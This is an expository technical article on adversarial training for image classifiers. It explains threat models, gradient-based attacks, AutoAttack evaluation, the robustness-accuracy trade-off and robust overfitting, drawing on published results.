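# Open problems in adversarial training: where robustness fails to generalise and what might fix it

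## What is adversarial training, and what had it failed to do by 2021?

Adversarial training is a way of making neural networks harder to fool. During training, an attack program searches for small changes to each input that make the network answer wrongly. The network then learns from the changed inputs, paired with their correct labels. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that sort each picture into one class from a fixed list ("cat", "ship", "truck").

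In work published in 2014, Christian Szegedy and co-workers revealed that a network could misclassify pictures it had previously classified correctly after changes too small for a person to see. A picture or other input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed a network labelling a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after every pixel value had moved by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reuses this illustration. The same altered picture often fools several networks of different design, so an attacker can prepare it on one network and use it against another. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists self-driving cars, face recognition and malware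 detection as areas where this weakness would matter.

### Which changes count

An attacker who may change a picture without limit can swap it for another one, so any claim about robustness needs a rule for which changes are allowed. Researchers call this rule a threat model. It normally allows every change whose size is at most a perturbation budget, written ε. This budget has a natural ceiling because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may move every pixel value by more than half of its range can turn any picture uniform grey, and no classifier could then identify it.

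Size can mean several things. Treat a picture as a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour. The change, written δ, is then a list of the same length, and three measures of it are in common use:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry of δ, ignoring its sign. A limit on it lets the attacker touch every pixel, each by a little. It is the most common choice.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
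- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries. Attacks under it tend to concentrate on a few pixels, and Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, shows one that is plain to the eye.

Adversarial training is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels square and consists of 3,072 numbers. The customary ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or 8 of the brightness levels in an image file, and the customary ℓ2 limit is 0.5. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 numbers by the full ℓ∞ limit produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 limit allows an attacker to change a single number by about 128 levels, roughly sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A network can therefore resist one kind of attack and still fail against the other.

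Most work also assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the network completely, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that even a linear classifier can have adversarial examples. Suppose the classifier multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, and labels the image "cat" when the total is above zero. If a picture of a cat scores 0.5, its margin is 0.5, which is how far the score has to fall before the label changes.

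The attacker may move each input by at most ε and wants the total to drop. The best plan is to lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one, always by the full ε. Each move takes ε|wᵢ| off the total. Added together:

w·(x + δ) = w·x − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, give the same derivation with the sign reversed, for an attacker who wants the output to rise. With 100 weights of 0.1, the ℓ1 norm is 10. For ε = 0.1 the attack costs 1.0, the margin goes from 0.5 to −0.5, and the label flips.

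Random noise of the same size does far less. If each input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.1, a fifth of what a flip requires. The attack works because every small change pushes the total in the same direction. Its effect also grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands. With 1,000 weights of 0.1, the same ε would lower the total by 10.

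Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model (logistic regression) trained to classify handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25, a large perturbation that still leaves the digits readable to people.

A deep network isn't linear, but over short distances it behaves enough like a linear model for the same trick to work. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss, L, is a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient gives, for every input number, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the directions and takes one full-sized step:

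x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

With the same ε, this made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the network on both ordinary and altered examples, weighted equally, its error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. However, attacks that took several smaller steps still defeated networks trained this way.

### The objective and one step of training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

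min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, and E for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner part, the maximum, by finding the allowed change that does the most harm, and the trainer solves the outer part by choosing weights for which even that change does little harm. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s, and other groups had applied the idea to neural networks by 2015. Mądry and colleagues turned it into the method that most later work copied.

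What makes the formula attractive is that it promises something about every attack in the set. If the inner maximum is small for an input, no allowed change can fool the network there. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs in small steps and returns to the allowed region whenever it leaves. On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8 brightness levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. For a batch of pictures, one round of training goes like this:

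1. **Start.** Add random noise to each picture, at most 8 levels per number. A number that was 100 might become 105.
2. **Gradient sign step.** Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and move every number by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. The 105 becomes 107, and after another step in the same direction, 109.
3. **Projection.** Bring back any number that has strayed too far. The original was 100, so the allowed range is 92 to 108, and 109 becomes 108. Numbers must also stay within what an image can hold, 0 to 255.
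4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3, seven times in all, with the weights held still.
5. **Weight update.** Pair the altered pictures with their original labels, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights so that the loss falls.

The next time the same picture comes up, the attack starts from a new random point and targets a slightly different network. The weight update uses only the altered picture.

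Step 5 needs justification because it treats the attacked pictures as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem says that, for smooth functions, following the gradient at the exact worst case reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because common network components have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also tested the attack by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks in the loss that it reached were far apart but had nearly the same height. From this they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

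Building the attack adds seven passes through the network to each weight update, and methods of this type are estimated to take 3 to 30 times as much computing time as ordinary training.

### What the accuracy figures mean

A network trained this way has a clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures it classifies correctly, and a robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes. Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% clean accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

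The network was the same throughout and only the attack improved. A successful attack shows that a picture is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't show that the picture is safe. Some of the pictures that survive would be misclassified under a better attack, so measured robust accuracy is always an upper estimate. Computing the true value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and researchers know of no efficient exact method.

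The overestimate can be large. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of it to PGD itself. PGD's results depend on a fixed step size that the tester has to guess. Also, when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 model in their tests kept 79.67% accuracy against an attack that used this loss, but only 41.16% against an attack with the same budget and a loss that ignores the scale of the network's scores. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients less useful to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

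Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, one with the usual loss and one with the scale-free loss. The third looks for the smallest change to the picture that changes the predicted class. The last, Square Attack, tries random alterations and keeps the ones that help. It uses no gradients, which makes it useful when gradients are misleading. AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four attacks fail.

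They ran it on 49 published models that use no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. (For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original paper had used an attack that needed far more computation.) A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell only slightly, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and a third from 31.4% to zero. Several methods reported to improve on standard adversarial training scored well below it.

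*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack to keep robustness claims comparable. The organisers test submitted models themselves. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture, since those features tend to defeat standard attacks without making the model much safer. The leaderboard treats AutoAttack as a minimum test, as Croce and Hein had described it, and also lists the lower accuracy if somebody later finds a more damaging attack.

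### The state of the problem in 2021

In 2021 Bai, Luo and colleagues published *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, which they believed was the first survey devoted to the method. They called adversarial training the most effective defence in practice, but reported that its standard form reached only about 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, compared with about 90% on MNIST.

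The 45% describes the 2017 method, and the record was higher by 2021. In spring of that year, RobustBench listed a CIFAR-10 model at 66.56%, though it had learned from extra data. The best CIFAR-10 figure has since risen to 75.28%, which *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reached by modifying an adversarially trained network. That figure was still the highest on the leaderboard when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models.

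Bai and colleagues organised the shortcomings around generalisation, meaning how well a trained network does on inputs outside its training set. The most visible shortcoming is lower accuracy on clean inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a drop of about eight points. Researchers disagreed about the reason. Some held that there is an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Others replied that in common image collections the classes lie further apart than an attacker can shift an image, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist, and they blamed the training methods.

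Networks also learned to withstand attacks on the pictures they had trained on but did much worse when new pictures were attacked. This is severe overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely. Bai and colleagues reported that the usual remedies helped little, apart from stopping the training early. A partial explanation from theory is that learning a robust classifier takes more data than learning an ordinary one.

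The remaining failure was against attacks not seen in training. The trainer has to choose a norm and a budget before training, but an attacker can use different ones. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 could fail against larger changes or changes limited in another norm. Bai and colleagues thought that this made the whole approach less reliable, and noted that researchers had studied the problem only occasionally.

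They named four directions for future work. One was to extend adversarial training beyond images to text, graphs, audio and reinforcement learning, where other researchers had already applied it successfully. The other three concern the method itself and correspond only loosely to the three failures.

Better min-max optimisation came first, because PGD solves the inner problem only approximately and does not certify that the network is safe. Bai and colleagues also hoped that solving the inner problem properly would help with unseen attacks, which seems only partly right. The objective takes the maximum only over the allowed set of changes, so even a perfect solution for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 would guarantee nothing about changes outside that set. Guarding against other attacks requires changing the set or finding a property that carries over from one set to another.

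Existing theory only partly explained the gap between training and test performance. One proposal for studying this overfitting was to examine how robustness, classifier type and data distribution depend on one another.

Bai and colleagues also proposed looking beyond adversarial training. By then dozens of variants existed, including ones with altered losses, gradually stronger attacks, or budgets that varied by image. Bai and colleagues cited evidence that many of these improved robustness less than their inventors claimed, and that ordinary settings such as the training schedule and stopping point accounted for much of the improvement. The AutoAttack results also suggest this. If the variants had mostly changed details, the limit might lie in adversarial training itself.

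Zhao and colleagues surveyed the field again in 2024 and drew up a different list. Their four main challenges were catastrophic overfitting (a sudden collapse that affects training with one-step attacks), fairness, trade-offs in performance, and training time. Reduced accuracy on clean data was still a problem by then, but unseen attacks did not have a separate heading.

The 2021 survey by Bai and colleagues covered only ℓp-bounded attacks on classifiers, such as those using the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, and assumed that training and test data come from the same distribution. Data in use often break that assumption, for example when the weather changes or a hospital buys a new scanner. The survey briefly mentions work on image corruptions and unfamiliar domains, but does not include the issue among its main problems. RobustBench has a separate ranking for common corruptions such as noise and blur,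 but it measures average accuracy on images that no attacker has chosen, so it does not test how well a network resists attacks when the data have also changed.

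## Why do adversarially trained models do worse on ordinary inputs?

Papers on robust models normally report clean accuracy next to robust accuracy. They seldom report an undefended model's accuracy on the same images, so readers can't tell how much the defence lowered accuracy. In July 2026, Bunzel made this comparison for 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings. Two use CIFAR-10, one uses CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), and one uses ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

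Bunzel compared each model's clean accuracy with several undefended references. One was the best undefended model on the public leaderboard Papers with Code. The gap to that model reflects architecture (the arrangement of layers) as well as the defence, because the best undefended models tend to have stronger architectures than the robust ones. Another reference was therefore an undefended network with the same architecture. For 94 of the 184 models matched in this way, nobody had published a figure for that architecture, so Bunzel used a close relative. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

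| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to matched architecture | Same gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

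The matched gaps better measure how much adversarial training itself reduces performance on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least reliable, since only ten of its 38 models have an exact match. Only two models in the collection beat their matched reference, each by about 0.4 points.

Even the most robust models to date are less accurate on ordinary inputs than the best undefended models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit trail the best undefended model by an average of 5.85 percentage points, and the ten most robust CIFAR-100 models trail by 21.21. The gap has narrowed over time, though. Robust ImageNet models averaged 62.56% clean accuracy among those published in 2019 and 77.35% among those published in 2024, while the best undefended accuracy rose only from 87.54% to 91.00%.

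### The case for an inherent cost

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. Each example has d + 1 features and a label, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are only weakly correlated with the label. Each is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

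With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its mean is 0.03, or three standard deviations, on the correct side of zero. Its sign therefore gives the right label 99.9% of the time. Using x₁ alone gives 95%, so a classifier built purely for accuracy will rely on the weak features.

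Suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. This is far too little to flip x₁, which is either 1 or −1, but it can shift the average of the weak features from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The classifier's accuracy then falls from 99.9% to 0.1%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every accurate classifier has this weakness here. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attacker's ε is at least 2η, then

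robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and 99% clean accuracy, this gives 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19, so robust accuracy is at most 19%. The reason is that the attack turns common examples into copies of rare ones:

- In 5% of ordinary examples, x₁ is wrong and the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy can fail on at most one in five of these. In the other four it has to go with the weak features against x₁.
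- Under attack, x₁ and the weak features disagree in the same way in 95% of examples, but now x₁ is right. The classifier can't tell these examples from the rare ordinary ones, so it still goes with x₁ at most one time in five. One fifth of 95% is 19%.

In the remaining 5% of attacked examples, both kinds of feature indicate the wrong class, and a classifier could get those right only by making more mistakes on ordinary examples. At 96% clean accuracy, the ceiling on accuracy under attack rises to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the ceiling is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only x₁. In this problem, robustness is well worth the loss of about five points of clean accuracy, but the loss is unavoidable.

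A second argument came with a new training method. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%, based on its accuracy under twenty steps of PGD.

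This split holds for any classifier, so it doesn't imply that lowering one part must raise the other. Zhang and colleagues gave an example of such a trade-off, in which a line is cut into stripes of width ε and the labels alternate from stripe to stripe. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always push a point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. If a classifier labels every point positive, its natural and robust error are both 50%.

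Their method, TRADES, lets the trainer choose how much weight each part gets:

min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture x with label y. The second compares the network's output on x with its output on the attacked picture x′, and is large when the attack changes the answer. In a small CIFAR-10 network, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lifted robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 added another six points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another five. On MNIST, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues took these results as confirmation of their theory. The results show that networks trained in this way have to trade one accuracy for the other, but they can't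 show whether a different network or more data would avoid the trade-off.

### Real image classes lie far apart

In both artificial problems, examples of different classes are so close that an attacker can turn one into the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this is true of real images. For every image in four standard datasets, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest image with a different label.

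On CIFAR-10, the two closest training pictures from different classes were 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, or 54 brightness levels. The closest test and training pictures from different classes were 0.220 apart. An attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 levels, so altering both pictures in a pair would bring them at most 16 levels closer. SVHN had the narrowest separation of the four datasets, 24 levels between training pictures, after Yang and colleagues excluded three duplicate or very noisy pictures out of 73,257.

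When classes are this far apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose every picture in one class is at least 2r from every picture in any other class, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a picture by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

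Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. The Tsipras result doesn't contradict them, because it applies only when the classes overlap and the attacker can reverse the weak features. Whether real photographs meet those conditions remains open, because the measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets, while the theorem's condition must hold for every picture that could occur. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that any close pairs of pictures from different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets, and so too rare to affect test accuracy much.

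### Why training may not find the classifier

The classifier in the proof requires the distance from an input to every possible member of each class, but a real classifier has only the training images to work from. A new photograph of a cat may be far from every dog in the training set and even farther from every cat, in which case the separation between classes doesn't help. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent on a neural network will find a suitable function. Yang and colleagues mention work by Bubeck and co-workers on an artificial problem where finding a classifier that is both robust and accurate takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate.

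In their own experiments, much of the problem was poor generalisation to new pictures. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of unaltered training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of unaltered test pictures, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for an undefended network. They then added dropout, a standard technique that reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised a TRADES network's accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% on clean pictures and from 54.37% to 62.41% under a ten-step PGD attack. An undefended network with dropout scored 96.66% on clean pictures, so dropout closed almost half of the gap in this case. It helped less on CIFAR-10, where adding it to standard adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 0.4.

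How can training on extra pictures with correct labels make a model worse on ordinary ones? Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found that it can happen even in a linear model with no noise. Their example has three weights to learn, and the training method picks the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1):

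1. The only training point is (0, 0, 1), with the correct value 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). The first weight is off by 1 and the others are right.
2. Add the point (1, 1, 0), also with its correct value, 1. The smallest weights that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right, is now off by 0.5.
3. If ordinary inputs vary much more along the second direction than the first, the new mistake matters more than the old one. When the variance along the second direction is ten times as large, the average squared error goes from 1 to 2.75.

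The extra point was correct and the model could represent the truth exactly, but the data were too few to determine all three weights, and the method chose poorly among the values that fit. With enough points to determine the weights, the extra point no longer makes the model worse. Adversarial training likewise adds correct points near each training picture, and a large network has far more weights than the data can determine.

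This account predicts that the loss in clean accuracy shrinks as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite trend, in which adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there were few training pictures, most clearly on MNIST, and fell behind ordinary training only when there were more. Theoretical work by Min and co-workers, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, suggests how both could be right. The gap in clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing if the attacker is weak, but it never closes if the attacker is strong enough to alter the true class. Standard image benchmarks look more like the weak case, since the usual attack budgets are small compared with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, but nobody has had enough labelled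 pictures to observe the gap disappearing.

Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy, robust self-training. An undefended network labels a large pool of unlabelled pictures, and a second network then trains adversarially on these and the original data. They prove that this removes the loss of clean accuracy in their linear setting. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra pictures, it raised the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8%, and accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. An undefended network had a clean accuracy of 95.2%, or 96.4% with the extra pictures. The gap in clean accuracy between networks with the same data therefore narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6.

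The effect on accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture, its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust training therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, and resisting the ℓ∞ changes that most researchers study may reduce it more than resisting other kinds. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. The case that robust training must reduce accuracy on standard image benchmarks therefore looks weak. But the separation result doesn't rule out a problem that Tsipras and colleagues identified. Even where a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may get part of their accuracy from patterns that an attacker can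 easily reverse, and a network that has to give up those patterns will lose accuracy until it learns something better.

### Remedies and what they gained

One group of methods gives each training picture its own budget. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argued that a budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10 is too large for some pictures, which lowers accuracy, and smaller than necessary for others, which limits robustness. According to *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023), their method raises a picture's budget by a constant factor during training after an attack on the picture fails, and lowers it after an attack succeeds.

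Clean accuracy improved but robustness dropped slightly, according to the 2021 survey by Bai and colleagues. They also objected that if the classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues measured, a budget of 8 levels is too large only for the boundary the network has learned so far, not for any picture in itself. Smaller budgets would then work around the weakness without fixing it. A related method, MMA, directly maximises each picture's distance from the boundary, but *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that it was no more robust against AutoAttack than standard adversarial training.

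Another approach combines two trained networks without changing how they are trained. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, took a weighted average of the class probabilities from a robust network and an undefended one, with at least half of the weight on the robust one. This works because a robust network's confidence tends to be much higher when its answer is right than when it is wrong, even under attack.

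Suppose the two networks' probabilities are added together, with a weight of 0.6 for the robust network and 0.4 for the undefended one, which always puts all its probability on a single class, as it does in MixedNUTS. On an ordinary picture of a cat, the robust network gives dog 0.40 and cat 0.35, but the undefended network classifies it as a cat. The totals are 0.61 for cat and 0.24 for dog, which corrects the robust network's mistake. If an attacker then alters the picture so that the undefended network classifies it as a truck, and the robust network gives cat 0.90 and truck 0.02, cat still wins by 0.54 to 0.41. MixedNUTS widens the difference between confident and uncertain predictions with a formula that has only three adjustable numbers, and neither network needs retraining.

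On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points over the best single robust model and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points, under AutoAttack and further attacks designed for the mixture. In Bunzel's comparison of 98 CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit, it has the smallest gap in clean accuracy, 4.27 points below the best undefended model. Such a favourable trade-off suggests that single robust networks had been losing more clean accuracy than their robustness required. However, the mixture has to run two networks on every picture, and it can't raise robust accuracy much because it depends almost entirely on the robust network under attack.

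*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) splits the two goals during training but produces one network of normal size. Two copies of the network train at the same time, one on unaltered pictures and one on attacked pictures, each with its own settings. A third copy keeps a running average of their weights. After an initial period (75 epochs, or passes through the data, on the CIFAR datasets), the method periodically resets both learners to this average, which stops them from drifting apart. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ changes.

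| Dataset and network | Standard adversarial training | Generalist++ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32% / 44.37% | 89.09% / 46.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.32% / 46.11% | 91.03% / 52.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10% / 23.87% | 62.97% / 23.96% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 57.74% / 25.64% | 66.66% / 26.86% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02% / 34.96% | 65.48% / 35.88% |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-2 | 68.46% / 38.14% | 68.92% / 39.60% |

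Both clean and robust accuracy rose in every row. By contrast, training a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an equal mix of the clean and adversarial losses raised clean accuracy to 87.34% but lowered robust accuracy to 40.06%. Separating the two goals therefore seems to help beyond just including clean images in training. On ImageNet, however, clean accuracy rose by only 1.5 points with the smaller network and 0.5 with the larger one, compared with an average matched gap of 8.5 points in Bunzel's comparison.

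*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compared two ways for a network's last layer to turn features, the list of numbers the network uses to describe a picture, into a class. The usual layer multiplies the features by a list of weights for each class and adds up the products. The alternative measures the Euclidean distance from the features to a central point for each class and picks the closest.

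Wang argued that the usual layer reacts more strongly than the distance-based layer to small shifts in the features. In an ImageNet network with the usual layer, the angle between a picture's features and the weights of its correct class averaged about 67 degrees. At that angle, a shift of a tenth of the features' length, aimed along the weights, changes the class score by about 25%. In a network with the distance-based layer, the angle was about 74 degrees, and the same shift changes the distance by at most 8% or so if the features and the central point have equal length. The stronger reaction helps the usual layer pick up fine differences between classes, but it also helps an attacker. If Wang is right, part of the trade-off comes from the network's design, which trainers could change. Wang's replacement combines both layers and, after brief retraining of the classifier alone, improved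 the robustness of existing adversarially trained models. But it contains abrupt switches that hide useful gradients from standard attacks, so Wang had to devise a special attack to test it, and the measured gains depend on how strong that attack is.

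## Why does robustness on the training set fail to carry over to the test set?

Robust networks lose accuracy on ordinary pictures partly because they generalise poorly, and they generalise much worse under attack. Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. By the end, it correctly classified 84% of its training pictures under a PGD attack, but only 43% of the test pictures. This 41-percentage-point difference is the robust generalisation gap. Ordinary training leaves a gap of less than 10 points on unaltered pictures.

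Robust overfitting is the fall in robust test accuracy when training goes on too long, which is distinct from the gap between training and test robustness. This network did best at epoch 103, when it withstood attacks on about 60% of training pictures and 53% of test pictures. Over the remaining epochs, its robust test accuracy fell by roughly ten points while its robust training accuracy rose by more than twenty. Most of the final gap therefore came from the rise in training accuracy, and stopping at epoch 103 would have recovered only the ten points lost on the test set.

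A network can also have a large gap between robust training and test accuracy without overfitting. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, trained one with a cyclic learning rate (the learning rate sets the size of each weight update). Its final robust test accuracy was 46.4%, which matched its best checkpoint but was 18 points below its robust training accuracy.

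### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Researchers usually train deep networks for as long as they can, because test accuracy tends to keep improving even after the network fits its training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that in adversarial training this practice lowers robust test accuracy. In their main CIFAR-10 run, they cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% while robustness on the training set kept rising.

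The same pattern appeared on four datasets and under two norms. The maximum perturbation was 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks (4/255 on ImageNet) and 128/255 for ℓ2 attacks on the smaller images. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and norm | Best robust test accuracy | Final | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
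| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

The learning-rate cut affects when robust accuracy starts to fall but doesn't cause the fall. With smoother schedules, robust accuracy changed more smoothly but still declined after its peak, and the peaks were lower. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy both at their best and at the end of training, but it still fell between the two. TRADES also overfitted, with robust accuracy falling from 55.9% to 49.4%. Training with one-step attacks overfitted too, and Rice and colleagues distinguished this slow decline from catastrophic overfitting, which is sudden.

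The obvious remedy is to stop at the peak. Choosing the peak by test accuracy would be a form of cheating, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training pictures and stopped a ResNet-18 when its robust accuracy on those was highest. This gave 53.1% on the test set, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that really was best there. They then compared the alternatives, each with its best setting:

| Remedy (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Final robust accuracy | Best during training |
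|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out pictures | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch of each picture) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of pictures and their labels) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 500,000 extra pictures with machine-made labels | 52.9% | 59.8% |

No remedy beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Only the extra images, combined with early stopping, clearly did better than early stopping alone, and their final result varied by several points from epoch to epoch.

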